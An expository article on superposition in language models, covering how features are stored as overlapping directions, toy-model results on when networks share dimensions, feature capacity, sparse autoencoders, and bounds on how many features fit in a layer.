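# How many concepts a language model can hold: superposition, interference and forgetting

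## What does it mean for a model to store a concept as a direction?

A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word or word fragment (a "token"). Its internal state varies with properties of the text, such as whether it is in French, mentions a particular bridge, or has a bracket still open. Researchers call these properties features. According to the leading account, each feature corresponds to a direction in a space with a few thousand dimensions, and there are far more features than dimensions, so the directions have to overlap. This overlap is called superposition. It is a central problem for mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their outputs, because overlapping features are hard to tell apart. It is also relevant to forgetting, because what a model learns later has to share the space with what it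 learned before.

### Activations and neurons

A model computes a series of lists of numbers, called activation vectors, for every token as it works through its layers. A list of d numbers can be treated as an arrow in d-dimensional space, so it has a length and makes an angle with other arrows.

In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, the main such vector is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel between layers. It begins as a vector for the token alone. Each layer takes a linear function of the stream as its input and adds its output back in, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the starting vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. Its width, d, is 768 in the small Pythia-160M and 4,096 in Pythia-6.9B and OLMo-2-7B, which have about seven billion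 parameters each (*Learning to Read Out*, 2026).

Two kinds of layer write to the stream. Attention layers carry information from one token's stream to another's. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers work on one token at a time. They expand the stream into a longer list of numbers, called neurons, apply a nonlinear function to each number separately, and project the result back down. A common nonlinear function is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues point out that, halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons in the layers so far outnumber the stream's dimensions by 100 to 1, and the stream has to carry their results to just as many neurons in later layers.

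The coordinates of the residual stream have no special meaning. One could rotate the whole space, adjust the weights to match, and get a model with identical behaviour. Neurons are different because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately. This gives features some reason to line up with single neurons, though they often don't.

### The linear representation hypothesis

The hypothesis says that an activation vector h is approximately a sum of feature directions, each scaled by how active its feature is:

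h ≈ f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_N w_N

Here N is the number of features, wᵢ is the direction of feature i, and fᵢ is its value on the current input, which is zero when the feature is absent. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) uses the example of the headline "Djokovic Overwhelms Nadal for the Wimbledon Title". The active features would include tennis, each of the two players, a championship match, an event in England and a decisive victory. The model's other features would contribute nothing.

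The features can be complicated functions of the text. Only the last step, from feature values to activation vector, is linear. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives a practical reason to expect this linearity. A layer first takes weighted sums of its input, so a neuron can pick out a feature in one step if the feature lies along a direction. A feature stored nonlinearly would take several layers to extract.

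Parts of the idea are older than language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces it to Geoffrey Hinton's 1986 work on distributed representations, in which a concept is a pattern across many units, and to neuroscientists who in the 1990s described natural images as sparse combinations of elements from a large learned set. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues studied word embeddings, which are vectors that a network learns for single words. They found that subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen", as if there were a direction for gender. But many such analogies fail. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that GloVe, a popular set of embeddings, solved 75% of them on one test and under 30% on a larger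 one. The current wording of the hypothesis, and most of the interest in superposition, dates from 2022 work on toy models, small networks in which researchers can inspect every feature direction.

Two kinds of evidence suggest that large models store concepts as directions. First, researchers can detect many properties with a linear probe, a classifier that takes a weighted sum of the activation's components. Second, adding a direction to the activation changes what the model does. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes the best-known case, a direction in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that was active for the Golden Gate Bridge across languages and in images. When researchers forced it to ten times its normal maximum, the model, asked about its physical form, said it was the bridge.

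A failed probe is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the researcher may have tested for the wrong feature. Lee and colleagues describe probes on a small network trained on records of the board game Othello. Probes for black versus white stones were right 62 to 75% of the time, while probes for "my stone" versus "your stone" reached 99%.

### Reading a feature back

Storing a feature is useful only if later layers can recover its value. Suppose a layer has two dimensions, and the feature "the text is in French" has the direction w₁ = (1, 0) while "the text is about tennis" has the direction w₂ = (0.6, 0.8). Both vectors have length 1, and the angle between them is about 53 degrees.

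A French text with no tennis in it, with French active at strength 2, produces the activation (2, 0). The reading for French is the dot product of this activation with w₁, which means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. This gives 2 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 2, which is correct. A French report of a tennis match, with French again at strength 2 and tennis at strength 1, produces the activation (2, 0) + (0.6, 0.8) = (2.6, 0.8), so the reading for French is 2.6. The extra 0.6 is the dot product of the two directions times the strength of tennis. The error is larger when reading tennis from the first text, where the result is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 even though the text has no tennis in it.

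The general formula, which Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, use to organise much of the theory, allows any readout vector v:

v · h = (v · wᵢ) fᵢ + the sum over all other features j of (v · wⱼ) fⱼ

The first term is the signal. The second is the cross-talk, or interference: whatever the other active features add to the reading. (Their version has a third term for anything in h that the features leave out.)

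Since v need not equal wᵢ, a better readout can sometimes remove the interference. The vector (1, −0.75) is at right angles to the tennis direction, and on the tennis report it gives 2.6 − 0.6 = 2, the right value for French, so overlap alone causes no error here. This no longer works once a third feature has another direction in the same plane, because v would have to be at right angles to two different lines, and only the zero vector is. With more features than dimensions, no set of linear readouts can recover every feature on every possible input.

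A nonlinear readout can still reduce this interference. If French never exceeds strength 1, its interference on tennis never exceeds 0.6, so a neuron that subtracts 0.6 and then applies a ReLU outputs zero on every French text without tennis. But the subtraction also reduces the output for a tennis feature of strength 1, with no French present, to 0.4.

### Polysemantic neurons, overlapping directions, superposition

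A polysemantic neuron responds to several apparently unrelated properties. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A simple rotation of the concept directions relative to the neurons also produces polysemantic neurons, so finding one does not by itself show superposition.

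Put two features on the axes of a two-neuron layer, with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). Each neuron responds to one feature. Now turn both directions by 45 degrees, to about (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Every neuron now responds to both features, so both are polysemantic. Yet the dot product of the two directions is still zero. With the features at strengths 2 and 1, the activation is about (0.71, 2.12), and dot products with the two new directions give back exactly 2 and 1. There is no interference, and the layer holds no more than it did before. Polysemanticity depends on the axes one chooses to look along, whereas overlap is a matter of the angles between feature directions, which a rotation leaves alone. (How far polysemantic neurons in real models do point to superposition is a question for later.)

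Superposition requires more than overlap between feature directions, because two features with the same direction would overlap completely and no readout could tell them apart. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines superposition, for a layer with fewer dimensions than features, by two conditions on a set of features. Each feature's direction must have a nonzero dot product with that of at least one other feature in the set, and a single decoder must be able to recover every feature's value to within a stated error.

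Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, two features in one dimension. The features have opposite directions, so h = f₁ − f₂, and each is independently 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. A decoder that reads f₁ as ReLU(h) and f₂ as ReLU(−h) is right unless both features are on, in which case they cancel and h is 0, just as when neither is on. If p is 1%, this happens on one input in 10,000, and the decoder accounts for about 99% of each feature's variance. The best linear decoder accounts for half, however small p is. A claim that a layer "holds" a certain number of features therefore means little unless we know how their values are read out and how often the features are on together.

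### Sparsity

The one-dimensional example works because its features are rarely active. This property is called sparsity, and it means that only a small number k of the N features a model can represent are active on any one input. Sparsity is plausible for text, since a paragraph about the Eiffel Tower, for example, seldom involves quantum physics.

Sparsity reduces interference, because the interference on any reading is a sum over only the active features, and a small k means fewer terms. It also makes it possible in principle to recover N values from d numbers when N is much larger than d, a problem that otherwise has no unique solution. Peng and colleagues state a sufficient condition for this, which is that no combination of at most 2k feature directions comes close to cancelling. If two different combinations of at most k features produced the same activation, their difference would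 be a combination of at most 2k features whose directions cancel exactly. The condition rules this out, so each activation has only one sparse explanation. Finding that explanation can still be hard, and a layer of a network has only one quick pass to do it.

The size of k in a real model is uncertain because nobody has a list of the model's features. According to *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), the published sparse autoencoders for the Gemma 3 models have target averages of about 10–20, 30–60 or 60–150 active units per token, depending on the version. The developers chose these targets, so they give a rough idea of what researchers consider workable but don't measure k in Gemma itself.

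A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the usual tool for finding feature directions that nobody has named in advance. It is a small, separate network trained on the activations of one layer. Its encoder multiplies an activation h by a matrix, adds a constant to each entry and applies a ReLU. This gives a list z of non-negative numbers called latents, usually many more than d. Its decoder assigns a direction to each latent and rebuilds the activation as the sum of those directions weighted by the latents, the same form that the linear representation hypothesis gives to h. Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where ĥ is the rebuilt activation. The first term penalises errors in ĥ. The second, the sum of the latents times a constant λ, pushes most of them to zero. Barez and colleagues explain that developers usually fix the decoder's directions at length 1, because training could otherwise lower the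 penalty without increasing sparsity, by shrinking the latents and lengthening the directions to match. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons. The person training the SAE chooses the number of latents, so it is not by itself a count of the model's features, and a given latent may not match one.

### Features that are not single directions

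Lee and colleagues separate a strong version of the hypothesis, that all features are directions, from a weak one, that some are. The strong version is false. Known exceptions include numbers, which several language models represent along a spiral, and token positions, which a recurrent network represents by concentric layers, like an onion's. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute, because a result for one feature in one model is weak evidence about others. Counting features by counting directions requires an intermediate version, that directions describe most features well enough.

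The days of the week are the standard exception to the idea that a model stores each concept as a single direction. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) grouped SAE latents with similar directions and found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B place the days in order around one circle and the months around another. They then intervened on the circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B and showed that the models use them to add days to a weekday or months to a month. They call such a feature irreducible because no rotation or shift splits it into two independent parts, or into parts that never occur together. Their amended hypothesis keeps the sparse sum but lets each term occupy its own small subspace instead of a line.

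The circle may not be one continuous feature. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, moved the activation of Llama-3.1-8B around the weekday circle in equal steps at an early layer. The output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly between days. Clock times in the prompt shifted the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart, and an irrelevant phrase such as "very rainy" shifted it about as much. Pushing the activation towards the next day had almost no effect on the hour the model predicted. These results suggest that the gaps between days do not represent times of day. The circle could count as one two-dimensional feature or as seven features in a plane, with dot products of roughly 0.5 to 0.7 between neighbouring vectors of length 1. The new evidence favours seven features, at least for weekdays in the models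 that Gupta and colleagues tested.

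## When does a network start to let features share dimensions?

Sharing dimensions lets a layer hold more features than it has dimensions, but the features then interfere with each other. Whether a network learns to share dimensions during training depends on how often the features are active, how much each one matters, and which nonlinear function follows. Most of the evidence comes from toy models, in which researchers choose the features.

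### The toy autoencoder

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues trained a small autoencoder, a network that has to reproduce its input after passing it through a narrower layer. The input x is a list of N feature values. Each feature is active with probability p, independently of the others, and an active feature takes a random value between 0 and 1. (Correlated features, which Prieto and colleagues studied, can settle into different arrangements.)

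The network first squeezes the list down to d numbers by computing h = Wx. The matrix W has one column per feature, and column i is the feature direction wᵢ, so h is the usual sum of directions weighted by feature values. The network then takes the dot product of h with every wᵢ, which in matrix form is WᵀWx. Each feature's readout vector is therefore its own direction. Finally, the network adds a constant bᵢ, the bias, to each result and applies a ReLU. The output is

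x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

and training adjusts W and b to minimise the average of

Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

The weight Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. In a language model, a feature would be important if it greatly improved the prediction of the next token.

Training leaves each feature in one of three states. A feature has its own dimension if its vector has a length near 1 and is at right angles to all the others. It shares dimensions if its vector has a substantial length but overlaps with others. If the length is near 0, the network has dropped the feature and outputs a constant for it.

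Elhage and colleagues trained this network on five features of different importance with d = 2. When all features were always active, the two most important got a dimension each and the network dropped the other three. At p = 0.2, the network dropped only the least important feature and arranged the other four in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At p = 0.1, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

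A network without the ReLU keeps only the d most important features, however small p is. Its loss is roughly

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − |wᵢ|²)² + Σ over i ≠ j of Iⱼ(wᵢ · wⱼ)²

The first sum falls as more features get a direction of length 1. The second penalizes every overlap, positive or negative, and in a linear network this penalty always cancels the gain from an extra feature. With a ReLU, when only feature i is active, at strength 1, the penalty becomes the sum of Iⱼ ReLU(wᵢ · wⱼ + bⱼ)², so a negative dot product adds nothing to it as long as the bias is not positive. A slightly negative bias can also remove small positive interference, as subtracting 0.6 did in the example of French and tennis.

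### Two features in one dimension

Shi and colleagues compare the error when two features, each with a value of 0 or 1, share a dimension with the error when one feature gets the whole dimension. If the network stores only f₁ and always outputs 0 for f₂, its squared error is 1 whenever f₂ is active, so the expected squared error is p, the probability that a feature is active. If the features share the dimension in opposite directions, h = f₁ − f₂, and the network uses a ReLU, it makes errors only when both features are active. They then cancel and the network misses both, so the expected squared error is 2p².

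| Arrangement | Expected squared error | At p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Drop one feature, output 0 for it | p | 0.05 |
| Drop one feature, output its average | p(1 − p) | 0.0475 |
| Opposite directions, best linear readout | p(1 − p) | 0.0475 |
| Opposite directions, ReLU readout | 2p² | 0.005 |

At p = 0.05, sharing with a ReLU cuts the error to a tenth of what it would be if the network dropped one feature and output 0 for it. Sharing has the lower error whenever p is below 1/2. Shi and colleagues point out that outputting the dropped feature's average is a fairer comparison, and sharing beats that only when p is below 1/3.

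The linear readout gains nothing from sharing. It can explain at most half of each feature's variance, because both features contribute equally to the variance of h. The best linear estimate of f₁ is p + h/2. At p = 0.05, this gives 0.55 instead of 1 when only f₁ is active, and −0.45 instead of 0 when only f₂ is active. Making both features rarer doesn't help, because the signal and the interference become rarer together. The ReLU avoids this limit by treating positive and negative values of h differently.

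Elhage and colleagues mapped when a trained network of this size shares its dimension. They varied the second feature's importance from a tenth to ten times that of the first and p from 1 down to 0.01, training ten networks for each combination. The networks shared the dimension only when the features were sparse, and the boundaries between the three outcomes were sharp. According to their calculations, the boundaries are sharp because each arrangement has its own loss curve, and the best W jumps from one arrangement to the other where two curves cross. Physicists call this kind of jump a first-order phase change.

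The map depends on details of the network. Shi and colleagues cite an exact calculation by Tom McGrath for the version without a bias, which has one more possible outcome. When both features are common and important, they can end up with the same direction, each with a length of about 0.71, so h contains only their sum.

### Three features in two dimensions

Now suppose three features have directions of length 1 in a plane, at 120 degrees to one another, so the dot product of any two directions is −1/2. If only the first feature is active, at strength t, the three readings are t, −t/2 and −t/2. The ReLU sets the two negative readings to zero, so recovery is perfect at any strength.

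With two features active at strength 1, each gets a reading of 1 − 1/2 = 1/2, so the network detects both but at half their strength. With all three active at equal strength, the directions cancel and h is zero, so no decoder can distinguish this input from one with no active features. If p is 0.05, two of the three features are active on about 0.7% of inputs, and all three on one input in 8,000.

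### Feature capacity

To describe how much of a dimension each feature has to itself, researchers use a quantity that Elhage and colleagues call feature dimensionality and Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, call capacity:

Cᵢ = |wᵢ|⁴ / Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²

The sum includes j = i, so a direction that overlaps with no other has capacity 1. For directions of length 1, the common shapes give:

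- Opposite pair: the dot product is −1, so C = 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2.
- Triangle: both dot products are −1/2, so C = 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3.
- Pentagon: two dot products are about 0.31 and two are about −0.81. Their squares add up to 1.5, so C = 1/2.5 = 2/5.

Scherlis and colleagues show that for uncorrelated features of equal variance, the capacity Cᵢ is also the share of feature i's variance that the dot product of h with wᵢ explains. The value of 1/2 for each feature in a pair is the same limit on linear readouts that we saw in the two-feature example.

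The capacities of all features add up to at most d. Scherlis and colleagues proved this first, and Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, give a shorter proof. Let F = WWᵀ, a d × d matrix, and suppose it has an inverse. The denominator of Cᵢ equals wᵢᵀFwᵢ. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

|wᵢ|⁴ ≤ (wᵢᵀFwᵢ)(wᵢᵀF⁻¹wᵢ)

and dividing by the denominator leaves Cᵢ ≤ wᵢᵀF⁻¹wᵢ. Summed over all features, the right-hand side is the trace of F⁻¹F, which is d. The pair, the triangle and the pentagon all reach the limit: 2 × 1/2 = 1, 3 × 2/3 = 2 and 5 × 2/5 = 2.

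Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions. As the features became rarer, their capacities clustered at 3/4, 2/3, 1/2, 2/5 and 3/8 instead of falling smoothly as the researchers had expected. Features arranged as a tetrahedron have a capacity of 3/4, and those arranged as a square antiprism, which has eight corners in three dimensions, have a capacity of 3/8. Over a wide range of p, most features were in opposite pairs. Larger shapes often split into smaller ones at right angles, which don't interfere with each other. For example, five features in three dimensions can form a triangle and a perpendicular pair, with capacities of 2/3 and 1/2 instead of 3/5 each. The researchers suspected that this geometry was "too elegant to be true" and partly peculiar to their toy model.

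*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) repeated the experiment and found that an undertrained network can look like one with superposition. With 20 features in 20 dimensions, features don't need to share, but when p was 0.01, about 82% of them appeared to overlap after 1,500 training steps. After 8,000 steps, every feature had its own dimension. Rare features appear in few training examples, so their directions take longer to settle.

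Bal also reports a new regime of "diffuse sharing", in which 160 features share 20 dimensions and each has a capacity of only about 0.08. That figure is probably an error, because Bal's formula has |wᵢ|² where the definition of capacity has |wᵢ|⁴, and the directions had an average squared length of 1.40. Correcting the formula gives a capacity of about 0.11, close to the 20/160 = 0.125 expected from an equal division.

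### Which features get their own dimension

Scherlis and colleagues treat capacity as a limited resource and ask how to divide it among features to minimize the loss. At the optimum, a little more capacity must reduce the loss by the same amount for every feature that shares dimensions, since otherwise moving capacity from one to another would help. A feature gets its own dimension if extra capacity reduces the loss by more than this amount all the way up to a capacity of 1. The network drops a feature if even the first small amount of capacity would reduce the loss by less.

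Whether any features share dimensions therefore depends on how the value of extra capacity changes as a feature gets more of it. If the value falls, the network does better by spreading capacity across features, but if it rises, the best allocation gives each feature either a full dimension or nothing.

To calculate the optimum exactly, Scherlis and colleagues used a different toy model. Its target is a single number, the sum of vᵢxᵢ² over all features, where vᵢ is the importance of feature i. Each of its d neurons squares a weighted sum of the inputs, and the network adds up the results. For independent features with mean 0 and variance 1, the expected loss is

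(κ − 1) Σᵢ (|wᵢ|² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σ over i ≠ j of (wᵢ · wⱼ)²

Here κ is the kurtosis, the average of xᵢ⁴, which is large when most of a feature's variance comes from rare, large values. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. As κ grows, representing the features correctly matters more relative to interference.

Features start to share dimensions when κ exceeds 3. At or below 3, the best network gives each of the d most important features its own dimension and drops the rest. Above 3, an intermediate group of features shares dimensions. Their importance lies between 2T/(κ − 1) and T, where T is the importance at which a feature gets its own dimension.

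Sparse features have high kurtosis. If a feature is active with probability p and its active values are uniformly distributed around zero, its kurtosis is κ = 1.8/p, and sharing dimensions becomes beneficial when p falls below 0.6. At p = 0.5, features share dimensions only over a narrow range of importances, down to T/1.3. At p = 0.05, the range extends down to T/17.5.

These numbers are for the quadratic model, and Shi and colleagues warn against applying the threshold to a different loss or to features that don't average zero. The general pattern does carry over. Scherlis and colleagues ran both their own model and the autoencoder with squares, ReLUs and GeLUs (a smooth relative of the ReLU). In their own model, features had to be sparse to share dimensions with all three functions.

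The two models differ in how features share dimensions. In the quadratic model, a feature's capacity rises steadily from 0 to 1 as it becomes more important, and all the features that share form one large overlapping group. In the autoencoder, capacity stays close to 1/2 over a large region because the features form pairs. With six features in three dimensions, the autoencoder made a feature share even when that feature was orders of magnitude more important than the others, which never happened in the quadratic model. Group size matters for interpretability because one can choose axes along which each neuron mixes only a few features when the groups are small, but not when there is one large group.

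### Larger toy models

Ivanov and colleagues trained 3,200 autoencoders with 1,024 features, 16 to 512 dimensions and many levels of sparsity. In nearly all of them, the capacities added up to almost d. The inequality in the proof above becomes an equality only if every wᵢ is an eigenvector of F, meaning that F changes its length but not its direction. Eigenvectors with different eigenvalues are at right angles, so the features fall into separate groups that don't interfere with each other. Within each group, the directions spread evenly over the dimensions they share.

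Scherlis and colleagues proved an equivalent result in 2022. Ivanov and colleagues add a way to find the groups from W alone and evidence that trained networks come close to full capacity, though they checked this only in toy models. Their result does little to determine the arrangement when all features belong to one large group, because many different arrangements are evenly spread. The fit was also worse for very rare features, some of which spread across several groups.

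Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, tested up to 10,000 equally important and equally frequent features, with an average of k = 50 active at once. In narrow networks the features still split into two groups, some with directions of substantial length and the rest with directions of almost zero length. The network always represented more features than its width d. As d increased, the represented share rose continuously until it reached 100%, at a width that grows roughly as k log(N/k), an expression that also appears in general bounds on width.

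The reason is the same as in the two-feature case. Dropping a feature adds loss proportional to p, while representing it alongside all the others adds loss proportional to p²(N/d) log(1/p). The second loss shrinks as the network gets wider, and at some width it falls below the first. Guo and colleagues derived this by treating the overlaps as random noise, with no pairs or pentagons, and their predictions closely matched the trained networks. When they made some features more frequent than others, the frequent ones were more likely to get a direction, and the network had to be wider to represent all of them.

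### Other activation functions and architectures

The pairs and triangles rely on features never being negative, so that a ReLU can delete negative interference. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026) show in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* that sharing dimensions can help even when features can be negative. Their features take positive and negative values equally often, and they replace the ReLU with an odd power q, such as 3, applied to each reading. Cubing leaves a reading of 1 unchanged and shrinks interference of 0.1 to 0.001.

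They measure how much the best network reduces the loss compared with one that always outputs zero. Without overlap, the reduction is at most of order pd, and a linear network can do no better with overlap. With overlap and a power function, the reduction can reach order pd^q if N is larger than d^q and p is at most about 1/d^q. For cubes (q = 3) and d = 10, this means a reduction of 1,000p instead of 10p, ignoring constant factors, when features are active on no more than one input in 1,000. For more frequent features, their upper and lower bounds are far apart, so the largest possible reduction is unknown. Their proof uses a carefully constructed set of directions, and they doubt that ordinary training would find it.

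Many recent language models use a mixture of experts, in which a component called the router sends each input to only a few of several smaller subnetworks, the experts. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, 2025) adds this design to the toy autoencoder. It compares an ordinary network with 100 features and 20 dimensions to versions that divide the 20 dimensions among 4, 10 or 20 experts. The more experts there were, the fewer features each dimension held. Features sent to different experts can't interfere, and each expert handles only some of the inputs.

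With two or three experts, the phase diagram also lost its sharp boundaries. The changes from dropped to shared to separate were mostly gradual, and at intermediate sparsity, networks with nearly the same settings often ended up in different states. Chaudhari and colleagues suggest that such models could be easier to interpret without a loss of performance. But in their experiments the ordinary network had a lower loss at every level of sparsity, though the gap narrowed as they added experts. Both kinds of network had the same total number of dimensions, but the mixture versions used only four or five of them on any one input.

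## How many features fit in one layer?

Toy networks can represent more features than they have dimensions. How many features could fit in a layer of a real language model depends on what "fit" means, and Shi and colleagues list seven different quantities that researchers have called capacity. A layer can easily hold a huge number of directions that barely overlap, but reading back the values of the active features takes more dimensions for the same number of features. How many more depends on the decoder and on whether it has to succeed on every possible input or only on most.

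| What has to be possible | Width d that is enough, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| No two directions overlap by more than μ | (log N)/μ² |
| Sparse optimisation recovers every input exactly | k log(N/k) |
| One linear readout per feature, error below ε on every input | k² (log N)/ε² |
| One linear readout per feature, error below ε on most inputs | k (log N)/ε² |

An example shows how much these requirements differ. It uses a layer with d = 4,096 and N = one million features, whose directions are random unit vectors. On each input, k = 50 features are active, all at strength 1.

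### Nearly orthogonal directions

A d-dimensional space has room for only d directions at right angles to one another, but many more if their dot products may lie anywhere between −μ and μ. In *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors*, Luisto (2025) gives the corresponding angles as 84 to 96 degrees for μ = 0.1 and within about half a degree of 90 for μ = 0.01.

Random directions are enough to show how many fit. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, give the standard argument. Build each vector from d entries, and toss a coin to make each entry +1/√d or −1/√d. Every vector then has length 1, and the dot product of two vectors is the average of d coin tosses, which is typically about 1/√d in size. The chance that it exceeds μ is at most 2exp(−dμ²/2). There are fewer than N²/2 pairs, so the chance that any pair exceeds μ is at most N² exp(−dμ²/2).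 As long as this is below 1, some outcome of the coin tosses keeps every overlap within μ. That holds for any N up to

exp(dμ²/4)

so the number of directions can grow exponentially with d. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma of 1984 leads to the same kind of count. It says that one can map any N points into a space of about (log N)/μ² dimensions while nearly preserving the distances between them. If the points are the tips of N perpendicular vectors, their images are N nearly perpendicular vectors.

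With d = 4,096 and μ = 0.2, the formula guarantees about 6 × 10¹⁷ directions. Lowering μ to 0.1 reduces this to 28,000. With d = 768 and μ = 0.1, the formula guarantees about 7, even though 768 perpendicular directions fit. Luisto warns that results of this type give poor estimates below several thousand dimensions, a range that includes many language models.

The Welch bound limits how small the overlaps can be. For N directions of length 1 in d dimensions, the largest overlap is at least

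√((N − d) / (d(N − 1)))

The bound follows from the N × N table of dot products between the directions. The diagonal entries are all 1, so the table's eigenvalues add up to N. At most d of them are nonzero, so their squares add up to at least N²/d. The squares of all the entries in the table have the same sum as the squared eigenvalues. Subtracting the N diagonal entries, which are each 1, leaves at least N²/d − N for the sum of the squared overlaps. Three directions at 120 degrees in a plane reach the bound exactly, with overlaps of size 1/2.

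In the example, the bound is 0.0156, almost exactly 1/64. This is also the typical overlap of two random directions, since √4,096 = 64. Random directions are therefore about as good as possible on average, though the worst pair among a million directions has an overlap of about 0.11.

Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, prove that the same floor applies to the average squared interference even when the readouts differ from the feature directions, as long as each readout gives the right value when its own feature is active alone. In their tests, random directions came within 0.05% of the floor, so a trained network that comes close to it hasn't necessarily learned a special arrangement. All 40 published decoder matrices they examined, most of them from sparse autoencoders, had more interference than random directions. Their average squared interference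 was 0.6% to 20% above the floor even with the best linear readouts. Sparse autoencoders trained in the same way on a randomly initialised model came within 0.7% of the floor, which suggests that the excess comes from what the models had learned rather than from autoencoder training alone.

### Recovery by sparse optimisation

Even when each pair of directions overlaps only slightly, a decoder may be unable to recover the features from their sum. For example, three evenly spaced directions in a plane are as far apart as possible, but they cancel when all three features are equally active.

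Compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing, studies this problem of recovering a long list of mostly zero values from a short list of measurements. In 2006 Emmanuel Candès, Terence Tao, David Donoho and others showed that a width of order k log(N/k) is enough. Of all the lists of N feature values that would produce the observed activation, their decoder finds the one whose absolute values have the smallest sum. If the feature directions are suitable, as random ones usually are, this recovers the values exactly for every input with at most k active features. In the example, k log(N/k) is about 500, so 4,096 dimensions suffice if the constant factor is below 8.

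Solving this optimisation problem usually takes more steps than a single layer can perform. A transformer could in principle spread the steps over several layers (Vompa, 2026, *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*), but nobody knows how far real language models do this.

Vompa found that decoding in several steps can help a sparse autoencoder, depending on the algorithm. The test replaced activations in Qwen3-4B with reconstructions from at most 32 latents and measured how much this raised the model's loss in predicting text. An ordinary one-step encoder raised the loss by 0.10. An encoder that chose one latent at a time, subtracting its contribution before choosing the next, raised it by 0.04, while one that revised all the latents together 16 times raised it by 0.13.

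### Recovery by one linear readout per feature

Garg and colleagues ask how wide a layer must be if each feature has one fixed readout vector. Each input has at most k active features, with values between −1 and 1. On every such input, the dot product of a feature's readout vector with the activation must be within ε of that feature's value. The designer may choose both the features' directions and their readout vectors.

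A width of order k² log N is provably enough for any fixed ε. The proof uses each feature's own direction as its readout, with random directions chosen so that all overlaps stay below ε/k. At most k active features can interfere with a reading, and each adds less than ε/k, so the total error is below ε. Putting μ = ε/k into the earlier count gives a width of about 4k²(log N)/ε².

For a million features with k = 50 and ε = 0.5, this comes to about 550,000 dimensions, which saves less than half compared with giving each feature its own dimension. The saving becomes large only when N is much bigger. A billion features would need about 830,000 dimensions, because the required width grows with the logarithm of N. For a fixed k, the number of features can therefore grow exponentially with the width.

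The second theorem shows that no choice of directions and readouts can do much better, because the width must be at least of order (k²/log k) log(N/k). The proof starts from a table whose entry in row i and column j is the dot product of readout i with direction j. The diagonal entries must be close to 1, or the readouts would give wrong values for their own features. The table also has rank at most d, because all the vectors are d-dimensional.

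Noga Alon proved that a table with ones on the diagonal and very small entries elsewhere must have a high rank. If d is too small, at least one pair of features must therefore interfere by more than ε/k. A single such pair does little harm, so Garg and colleagues apply the theorem to every group of about N/(4k) features and show that each group must contain such a pair.

We can draw a network with a point for each feature and a line between any two features that interfere. Turán's theorem gives the minimum number of lines in a network where every large group of points contains at least one, and it implies that this network has a great many. Some readout must then pick up more than ε/k from each of at least 2k other features, and at least k of these contributions have the same sign. An input that activates k features whose contributions share a sign, all at full strength, produces an error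 above ε, which contradicts the requirement.

The theorem describes how the width grows but leaves the constant unspecified, so it doesn't give a maximum number of features for a particular model. Shi and colleagues also note that it applies when k is at most of order log N and N is large enough. In the example, k is 50 and log N is only about 14.

The proof has to work with readouts because a feature's direction only needs to be nearly orthogonal to other features' readouts, not to their directions. This is why French could be read without interference from tennis even though their directions overlap.

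Garg and colleagues take this to an extreme. A slightly simplified version of their construction starts with nearly orthogonal vectors cᵢ of length 1, one per feature, and adds two new dimensions with unit vectors a and b along them. Feature i has the direction cᵢ + 3a and the readout cᵢ + 3b. The directions of different features now have a cosine similarity (the dot product after scaling both vectors to length 1) of about 0.9, and so do their readouts, while a feature's direction and its own readout have a similarity of only 0.1. Yet the dot product of readout i with direction j is still cᵢ · cⱼ, so the interference is the same as before. This works only because the vectors are longer than 1. If all directions and readouts have lengths close to 1 and the errors are small, each readout must nearly match its direction, and different directions must be nearly orthogonal.

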